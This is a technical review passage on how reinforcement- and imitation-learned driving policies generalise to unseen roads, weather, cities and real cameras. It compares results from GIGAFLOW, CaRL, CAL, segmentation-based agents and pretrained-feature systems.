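The policy scored well in CARLA, but it had trained on CARLA's maps. Two collections of real driving scenes are better tests because their roads and traffic were not in the training data. The policy scored 93.8 out of 100 on 1,118 nuPlan scenes from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. The best earlier system, built for nuPlan, scored 92.2.

Cars drive on the left in Singapore and on the right in the American cities. Mirroring a town with right-hand traffic gives it left-hand traffic, so the mirrored maps may have prepared the policy for this change.

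A larger test used 44,097 Waymo scenes. The policy had a collision in 0.43 per cent of them, compared with 4.59 per cent for a planner trained to imitate Waymo's recorded drivers. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 187 of the policy's collisions and judged that it could have avoided only five. In most of the others, a simulated car drove into the policy's car or the scene began with a collision already under way.

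The Waymo scenes last only 8 seconds, and the cars in both collections usually cover less than 100 metres. The other cars keep their distance using variants of a simple formula. This behaviour was new to the policy but less varied than human driving. The policy also received the road and traffic as lists, so it never had to interpret an image. However, those lists came from automatic labelling of real sensor data and contained some errors, such as wrong traffic-light states and road users that appeared late.

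### Similar inputs with much weaker results

Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce this approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use the policy in a real car. They gave the policy similar inputs: the 63 nearest objects, 200 road segments, traffic lights, the next two points on the route, and the car's position in its lane. One of their networks combined each list by taking maximum values, much as GIGAFLOW's does, and the other was a transformer.

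| | GIGAFLOW | Tartu, maximum values | Tartu, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving experience | 9,500 years | 630 years | 57 years |
| Network parameters | 6 million | 0.6 million | 0.6 million |
| Score on CARLA test routes | 93 | 30 | 29 |
| Waymo scenes with a collision | 0.43% | 4.32% | 2.20% |

CARLA's maps were new only to the Tartu policies, but the Waymo roads were new to all three policies. On the Waymo roads, the Tartu policies collided five to ten times as often as GIGAFLOW, so a similar form of input does not guarantee similar performance on new roads. The amount of experience does not fully explain the difference, because the transformer had less than a tenth of the other Tartu policy's experience but collided half as often.

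Some of the failures in CARLA look like failures to generalise. The policies sometimes stopped midway through tight turns even when there was room to continue, and Sisask and colleagues suspect that Tartu has few such turns. But the low scores also reflect differences in the rules. Of 110 red-light violations by the transformer, about 84 per cent occurred when the light changed after the car had crossed the stop line, which the training rules allowed but CARLA penalises. In the rest, the policy had learned to drive around the stop line through the oncoming lane, where crossing carried no penalty.

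Avoiding collisions carried over to CARLA much better than obeying its rules did. The transformer had 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian across three sets of CARLA routes. Sisask and colleagues consider this broadly similar to GIGAFLOW's record. In training, drivers were penalised for collisions unless their randomly chosen penalty weight was zero, but they were never penalised for ignoring stop lines. When the researchers hid the stop lines in 63 test scenes on the Tartu map, the policy's behaviour changed in only one.

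### CaRL: a bird's-eye picture with enough training

Jaeger and colleagues showed in 2025 that a bird's-eye picture can work well too. Their agent, CaRL, receives a segmented picture drawn from the simulator's true state and learns with a small convolutional network. It trained for 300 million steps in CARLA, 300 times as many as Driver Dojo's picture agent.

At each step, the agent's reward is the percentage of the route it has just completed, multiplied by penalties between 0 and 1 for faults such as speeding. A collision ends the drive, so the agent earns no further reward. The driving score on long CARLA routes rose from 31 to 64 out of 100 when training increased from 10 million to 300 million steps. The larger run also used 16 times as much experience in each update, so the additional steps may not account for all of the gain.

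The reward mattered as much as the scale of training. In an earlier comparison with the same picture and algorithm, Jaeger and colleagues trained one agent on Roach's detailed reward and another on their own simpler one. With small updates, the agent with Roach's reward scored 34 and the other scored 21. With updates four times as large, the agent with Roach's reward often stayed still and scored 2, while the agent with the simpler reward scored 38. An experiment that compares two inputs under only one reward and one update size could therefore get the opposite result under another setting.

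CaRL's scores do not measure performance in new towns. Both of its tests allow training on the test roads, and Jaeger and colleagues state that they have not investigated unfamiliar towns. They trained a separate version for nuPlan, for 500 million steps. CaRL scored 90.6 on the same nuPlan scenes that GIGAFLOW drove, with traffic that reacts to the car.

GIGAFLOW scored higher, at 93.8, even though it had never trained on nuPlan's roads. The two agents differ in input, network and reward, and GIGAFLOW trained for 2,000 times as many steps, so it is unclear from this comparison which difference mattered most. Still, the result shows that broad experience elsewhere can help an agent at least as much as practice on the roads in the test.

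### Variety of experience and form of input

With the same input, more varied training can determine whether a policy drives or fails. Sisask and colleagues gave each car in training a hidden error of up to 10 per cent in how strongly it responded to steering and acceleration commands. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little in CARLA, where cars respond differently, so they made no meaningful progress. Toromanoff and colleagues saw a similarly large improvement in a new European town when they added another European town to the policy's training.

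The amount of training also matters, even when the kind of input stays the same. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested GIGAFLOW at several stages of training on a road where a blockage forced several lanes to merge into one. After a billion steps, only cars in the right-hand lanes got through. After 10 billion, cars on the left sometimes did, and after 100 billion, every car got through reliably.

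By comparison, changing the input in the Carnegie Mellon study changed scores in the new town by at most 12 points. That is a modest effect, but the agents' scores were often close to 100 per cent, which left little room for a larger one. A short list of inputs may also reduce the variety an agent needs in training. MTA-RL's policy trained for only two million steps in one town and still covered most of its routes in two others.

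The form of the input also determines how varied an agent's training can be. At the speed of Rowe and colleagues' simulator, drawing a trillion simple camera views would take more than seven months, before counting the time to train a network on them, while GIGAFLOW's entire training took less than ten days. Condensed inputs may therefore help agents on new roads largely by letting them practise quickly on many kinds of road and traffic. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest that spreading the work over more computers could make self-play with realistic camera images practical in the coming years. Such an experiment could test whether a camera agent with equally varied experience would do as well.

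## New weather, new cities and real cameras: when perception fails

The agents that coped best with new roads, such as GIGAFLOW's, trained on exact lists of lanes and vehicles from a simulator. On a real road, a network has to estimate this information from camera images or lidar, and low sun, snow or an unfamiliar street can make the estimates wrong. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* took its inputs from the simulator and assumed that current perception systems could predict them with reasonable accuracy. If they can't, a change in appearance can make an affordance agent fail as easily as one that drives straight from pixels.

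### Separating perception error from policy error

Suppose R_pred is a policy's success rate with predicted affordances and R_oracle is its success rate with the simulator's true values. Testing the same policy with both inputs, in the training town and in a new one, gives four scores. The loss between towns, R_pred(training) − R_pred(new), is then the sum of two parts:

policy part = R_oracle(training) − R_oracle(new)

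perception part = [R_oracle(new) − R_pred(new)] − [R_oracle(training) − R_pred(training)]

The policy's share of the drop in performance is how much worse the agent drives in the new town than in the training town when it is given exact (oracle) values. Perception's share is how much more the errors in predicted values reduce performance in the new town than in the training town. Suppose a policy completes 90 per cent of drives in the training town with oracle values and 80 per cent with predicted ones, and 85 and 50 per cent in the new town. With predicted values, its completion rate falls by 30 points, of which the policy accounts for 5 and perception for 25.

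New weather in a familiar town is the simplest case. Oracle affordances stay the same in rain, so almost all of the drop in performance comes from perception, unless the road is also slippery. Researchers can look for the faulty estimate by replacing one predicted affordance at a time with its true value. If a car stops drifting out of its lane when it receives the true distance to the centreline, its estimate of that distance was at fault.

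Perception and policy partly depend on each other. A policy that keeps a long gap can tolerate a larger error in the distance to the car ahead than one that follows closely, so how accurate perception must be depends partly on the policy. A policy trained only on exact values may also do badly with predicted ones because its training included no errors.

The average size of the errors is a poor guide to their effect. Sauer and colleagues steer Conditional Affordance Learning (CAL) by this rule, plus a damping term:

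steering = angle + arctan(k × offset / speed)

Here the angle is the car's angle to the road, the offset is its estimated distance from the centreline, and k is a tuning constant. If the network always adds 0.8 metres to the offset, the car settles where the estimate is zero, 0.8 metres from the true centreline in the opposite direction to the error. If the error flips between plus and minus 0.8 metres from one frame to the next, the steering corrections mostly cancel. The average absolute error is 0.8 metres in both cases, but only the lasting error moves the car towards the kerb. The tree shadows that made CAL drift off the street seem to have caused this lasting error.

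Oracle values can also fail in a new city, because they are exact only under the designer's definition. CAL's red-light affordance covers a rectangle between 7.4 and 14 metres ahead of the front axle and between 0.8 and 5.8 metres to the right, where CARLA's original towns have their lights. A red light hanging over the far side of an American junction would usually be outside this rectangle, so the oracle value would be "no red light". Swapping in oracle values would then count the resulting violation as a policy error, even though the definition is at fault.

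### Conditional Affordance Learning on NoCrash

On the original CARLA benchmark, CAL did much better in the new town than a network that imitated human drivers. Its results on NoCrash, where a collision ends the drive, are far worse. Codevilla and colleagues report these percentages of completed drives:

| Traffic | Town 1 | Town 1, new weather | Town 2 | Town 2, new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
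| Empty | 81 | 85 | 36 | 25 |
| Regular | 73 | 68 | 26 | 14 |
| Dense | 42 | 33 | 9 | 10 |

New weather alone did little harm on empty streets, but the new town cut the completion rate by more than half. Sauer and colleagues trained CAL on images from one town, randomly altering their colour, contrast and brightness and adding blur and noise. These changes imitate some effects of weather but do not produce unfamiliar kerbs or buildings.

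The imitation network that CAL had beaten on the original benchmark completed 48 per cent of the drives without traffic in the new town, compared with CAL's 36 per cent. It matched CAL in regular and dense traffic. Most of this reversal is probably due to CAL often hitting railings and other fixed objects in the new town, since the original benchmark did not count those collisions as failures.

Published tables give different dense-traffic figures for CAL. Codevilla and colleagues' main results list 42 per cent in Town 1 and 9 per cent in Town 2, a drop of 33 points. Their breakdown of how drives ended lists 16 and 10.67 per cent, a drop of about 5 points. The breakdown seems to have swapped the columns for CAL and another system, MT. For the new town in new weather, its CAL column has 57, 32 and 15 per cent at the three traffic levels, which match MT's main results to within a point, and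 its MT column matches CAL's main results. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* copied from both tables and so contains both versions. *Label Efficient Visual Abstractions for Autonomous Driving* (Behl, Chitta and colleagues, 2020) also lists 9 per cent for Town 2, so 42 and 9 are the figures to use.

In the breakdown, with its columns corrected, collisions with fixed objects ended 12 per cent of CAL's drives in Town 1 and 57 per cent in Town 2. The columns as printed give 9 and 45 per cent, which would support the same conclusion. CAL's hand-written controller was the same in both towns and there was no traffic, so the most likely cause is that the network misjudged the car's position or angle on unfamiliar streets. Sauer and colleagues had already driven the same controller on true affordances in Town 1 to collect their training data. Repeating this in Town 2 would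 show how much of the loss came from perception.

### How far the oracle contrast goes

The Carnegie Mellon agent that received oracle affordances completed 95 per cent of dense-traffic drives in Town 1 and 91 per cent in Town 2. If CAL had the same policy as this agent, 4 of the 33 points CAL lost could be attributed to the policy and 29 to perception. Their policies differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

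CAL's controller follows hand-written rules, while the other agent learned its policy by reinforcement learning. Only CAL faced pedestrians, and the two agents drove in different versions of the simulator. Behl and colleagues found that in CARLA 0.8.4, the version CAL used, even the simulator's own expert driver, with full access to the true state, completed only 41 per cent of dense drives in Town 2. In the newer version, the built-in autopilot completed 60 per cent. CAL's 9 per cent should therefore be compared with the expert's 41 per cent. Heavy traffic doesn't explain CAL's result on the empty streets, where the expert completed 96 per cent.

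The largest difference may be how the agents received the route. The Carnegie Mellon agent received it as exact points, so it never had to find the lane in an image. CAL received only a turn command and had to estimate its position in the lane, and that estimate seems to be where it failed most. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence about the value of exact lane position than about affordances for traffic.

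### A learned policy on predicted affordances

Ahmed, Abobakr and colleagues (2022), in *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning for Training Autonomous Driving Agents in Urban Areas*, replaced the hand-written controller with reinforcement learning. They trained one network on labelled sensor data to predict affordances, such as whether a traffic light requires the car to stop. They trained a second network to turn these predictions, a planned route and measurements of the car's motion into actions. For this second network they used deep deterministic policy gradient, which trains the policy with the help of a critic.

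The system was tested in CARLA in an unseen town under different weather conditions, where it reportedly generalised well and outperformed the methods it was compared with. Unlike the tests of oracle agents, this covers the whole chain from sensors to actions. It doesn't by itself separate the two kinds of error, because a good score could come from accurate predictions or from a policy that tolerates poor ones.

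Ahmed and colleagues also ran the perception network on recorded video of real highways and suburbs, and described its predictions as promising. The policy did not drive in that test, so the results don't show what would happen after a bad prediction.

### Explicit vision in unfamiliar places

In *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019) gave agents more explicit information about a scene than a few predicted affordances. Along with the camera image, the agents received maps of the same view showing the distance to each pixel, the direction each surface faces, the category of each object, the motion between frames and the surface colour without lighting.

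Their agents drove in Grand Theft Auto V and learned by imitating the game's autopilot, mostly from 100,000 frames, or about 3.5 hours of driving. The agents controlled only the steering, while a conventional controller held the speed at 25 miles per hour in the city. Routes averaged 250 metres, any damage to the car ended the drive, and the test areas did not overlap with the training areas.

Three agents help to separate perception from policy:

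- one received true maps from the game engine
- one received maps that a network predicted from the image
- one had the same network structure as the second, but no map labels, so it had to find its own features by imitating the steering

On city training routes, the three agents performed similarly, completing 97, 100 and 97 per cent of drives. In new areas, the agent without labels needed about ten times as much driving data to match the agent with predicted maps, and still did worse than the agent with true maps. Adding all the true maps to an image-only agent's input roughly doubled its success rate.

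The image-only agent had therefore learned to drive its training streets about as well as the others, but its features were less useful elsewhere. This is evidence against the expectation that features learned from the driving task alone generalise better. It isn't evidence for short inputs, because adding the maps to the image made the input several times larger. The benefit came from labels for surfaces, distances and objects. The maps helped even though a small network predicted them, so they did not have to be perfect.

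Zhou and colleagues also trained an agent to fight in the shooting game Doom. It learned from its own play, by predicting how its actions would change its health, ammunition and score. This training is closer to reinforcement learning than the driving experiments, although the agent learned from those three measurements rather than a single reward. Giving it true maps increased the number of enemies it killed by more than 20 per cent.

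*Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* (2019) tested the same idea with reinforcement learning. Its agents navigated complex environments using the output of ready-made vision networks, such as a distance estimator or an edge detector, instead of raw images. They learned faster, generalised better and reached higher final performance than agents that learned from scratch. No single vision output was best for every task, so the researchers computed a set intended to cover tasks they had not tested. Zhou and colleagues describe the settings as static and indoor, so the agents did not have to predict how anything else would move.

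### How coarse a segmentation is enough

Behl and colleagues asked how much detail a segmented image needs. In their system, a vision network segments the camera image, and a policy uses that segmentation, the car's speed and a turn command to drive. The policy learned to imitate CARLA's expert from about ten hours of driving in Town 1. The vision network also trained only on Town 1, so Town 2 was new to both.

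Six segmentation categories were enough for the policy: road, lane marking, vehicle, pedestrian, green light and red light. The standard fourteen also distinguish buildings, fences, poles and vegetation, but an agent with true segmentation did slightly better with six or seven categories than with all fourteen. Merging lane markings with the road, which left five categories, cut the success rate from 67 to 29 per cent.

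The object outlines in the training labels could also be rough. The researchers trained one vision network on 6,400 finely labelled images with fourteen categories, which they estimated would take 7,500 hours to label by hand. They trained another on 1,600 images with six categories, with plain boxes marking vehicles, pedestrians and lights, and estimated the labelling at 50 hours. In the new town and weather, the policy using the first network completed 50 per cent of drives and the one using the second completed 58 per cent. Boxes may have made learning easier by hiding the ragged edges that a segmentation network produces.

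These scores also give a rough breakdown of the failures in new conditions. Averaged over the three traffic levels, the expert completed 78 per cent of drives, the imitator with true segmentation 67 per cent and the imitator with predicted boxes 58 per cent. The expert therefore failed on 22 per cent of drives, imitation added 11 percentage points to the failure rate, and imperfect perception added another 9. The breakdown is approximate because boxes and true outlines are different inputs and the scores may average different numbers of training runs. It covers only the new conditions and does not show how much performance was lost between towns.

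A nine-point drop is small compared with what happened to CAL, which suggests that perception doesn't have to fail badly in a new town. One difference is that Behl and colleagues' policy trained on the vision network's own output, including its mistakes. Another is that a segmented image still shows the shape of the road when some of its pixels are wrong, while a controller given a single wrong number for the lane position has nothing to check it against. Behl and colleagues raise a related objection, that failures in the design of affordances cause errors the system can't recover from. In the new town with familiar weather, their best policy using boxes completed 87 per cent of drives on empty streets and 41 per cent in dense traffic, where it equalled the expert. CAL completed 36 and 9 per cent.

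Segmentation also made training more reliable. Over five training runs that differed only in random seed, the policy using boxes averaged 58 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. A network that learned to drive directly from camera images averaged 26 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points. Behl and colleagues expect these benefits to extend to reinforcement learning, but they tested only imitation learning.

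### General-purpose features in snow, at night and in cities

Newer systems often use an existing vision model trained on huge numbers of ordinary images. Those images probably included snow and darkness, even if the driving policy's own training did not. *See Less, Drive Better* (Mallak, Aasi and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier system of this kind, Drive Anywhere, which divides the camera image into patches and uses BLIP-2, a model trained on images and text, to compute a list of features for each patch. BLIP-2 stays frozen, and only a small policy on top of it learns to drive.

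Mallak and colleagues suspected that the patches contain much of the same information, because BLIP-2 mixes information from the whole image into each one. They found that 17 of 64 directions of variation accounted for 90 per cent of the variance in the features. This duplication can lead a policy to rely on coincidences in the training scenes. Their remedy, *stochastic patch selection*, blanks a random half of the patches in every frame. The policy can't depend on any particular patch, because each one is missing half the time.

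The policies learned to stay in lane and avoid obstacles from correct actions supplied by a controller with access to the simulator's true state, rather than from reward. The simulator, VISTA, builds its scenes from about two hours of real driving footage. Training covered rural roads in dry summer weather, in daylight and with other cars present.

The table gives the average fraction of a roughly 20-second drive that each system completed before it left its lane, came too close to something or pointed more than 30 degrees away from the lane. All three systems scored 1.00 in the training conditions. The other cars in these tests were unfamiliar types.

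| Conditions | No pretrained model | Drive Anywhere | Patch selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural, snow, day | 0.14 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Rural, dry, night | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| City, dry, day | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| City, rain, day | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| City, dry, night | 0.45 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Average of all 14 unfamiliar conditions | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.90 |

Most of the improvement came from the pretrained model, which raised the average from 0.55 to 0.84. It almost eliminated the effect of snow, which had severely hurt the network trained only on driving. With patch selection, the policy still did worse in a city on a dry summer day than on a snowy country road, although the city test kept the season, weather and light of the training data. General-purpose features seem to help more when a familiar road looks different than when the kind of place changes.

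The gain from patch selection itself is probably smaller than 6 points. Mallak and colleagues trained nine variants, which kept different shares of the patches or removed them in different ways. The best scored 0.90, but the average was 0.88. Eight of the nine still did better than Drive Anywhere, so the benefit is unlikely to be luck.

A system that first divided the image into objects and then described each object with a pretrained model scored only 0.47 on average and 0.72 in the training conditions. Mallak and colleagues suggest that the dividing step sometimes missed parts of the scene, so the policy never received them. Predicted affordances carry the same risk, because the policy can't use anything the perception stage drops.

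### Real cars

There is much less evidence from real roads, especially for reinforcement learning. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, examined about 100 papers that used CARLA and list the move from simulator to reality as a persistent challenge. They describe a method by Xing and colleagues that trains a network to separate features specific to one setting from features that settings share, so that a reinforcement-learned policy can transfer without further training. They also cover a study that compared three reinforcement-learning algorithms on a child's ride-on toy car.

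Keeping raw images from the policy can make it easier to move from a simulator to a real vehicle. Behl and colleagues describe a 2018 system by Müller and colleagues whose policy received only a map of which pixels were road. It learned to keep its lane in CARLA and then did so on a physical toy vehicle on empty roads. The simulator's colours and textures didn't have to match the real ones, as long as the vision network could find the road in both. Gigapixel addresses the same problem by adapting its perception network to photographs and keeping its planner fixed.

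On full-size cars, the road demonstration of *DriveZero*'s reinforcement-learned teacher comes closest to testing an affordance agent with predicted inputs, but the paper reports no distances or intervention counts. Wayve's 2018 car drove only on the road where it had trained, so that experiment did not test transfer to new roads.

Mallak and colleagues tested their best policy in a Lexus SUV with one forward camera and no further tuning. The car followed its lane on a country road in a public park in spring. It also took the correct path and avoided cones and boxes in a dim underground car park that had no clear lanes and was unlike anything in training. They use safety-driver interventions as their measure for real-world tests, but the main text doesn't report how many there were. The gap between simulator and reality was also smaller than usual, because VISTA's images come from real footage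 rather than a game engine.

Slow processing could limit this approach on the road. Patch selection made the system about 2.4 times as fast, but the main feature-extraction step still takes 1.1 seconds in the published timings. A car at 30 km/h travels about 9 metres in that time, which is more than the 8.2-metre range of CAL's hazard signal.
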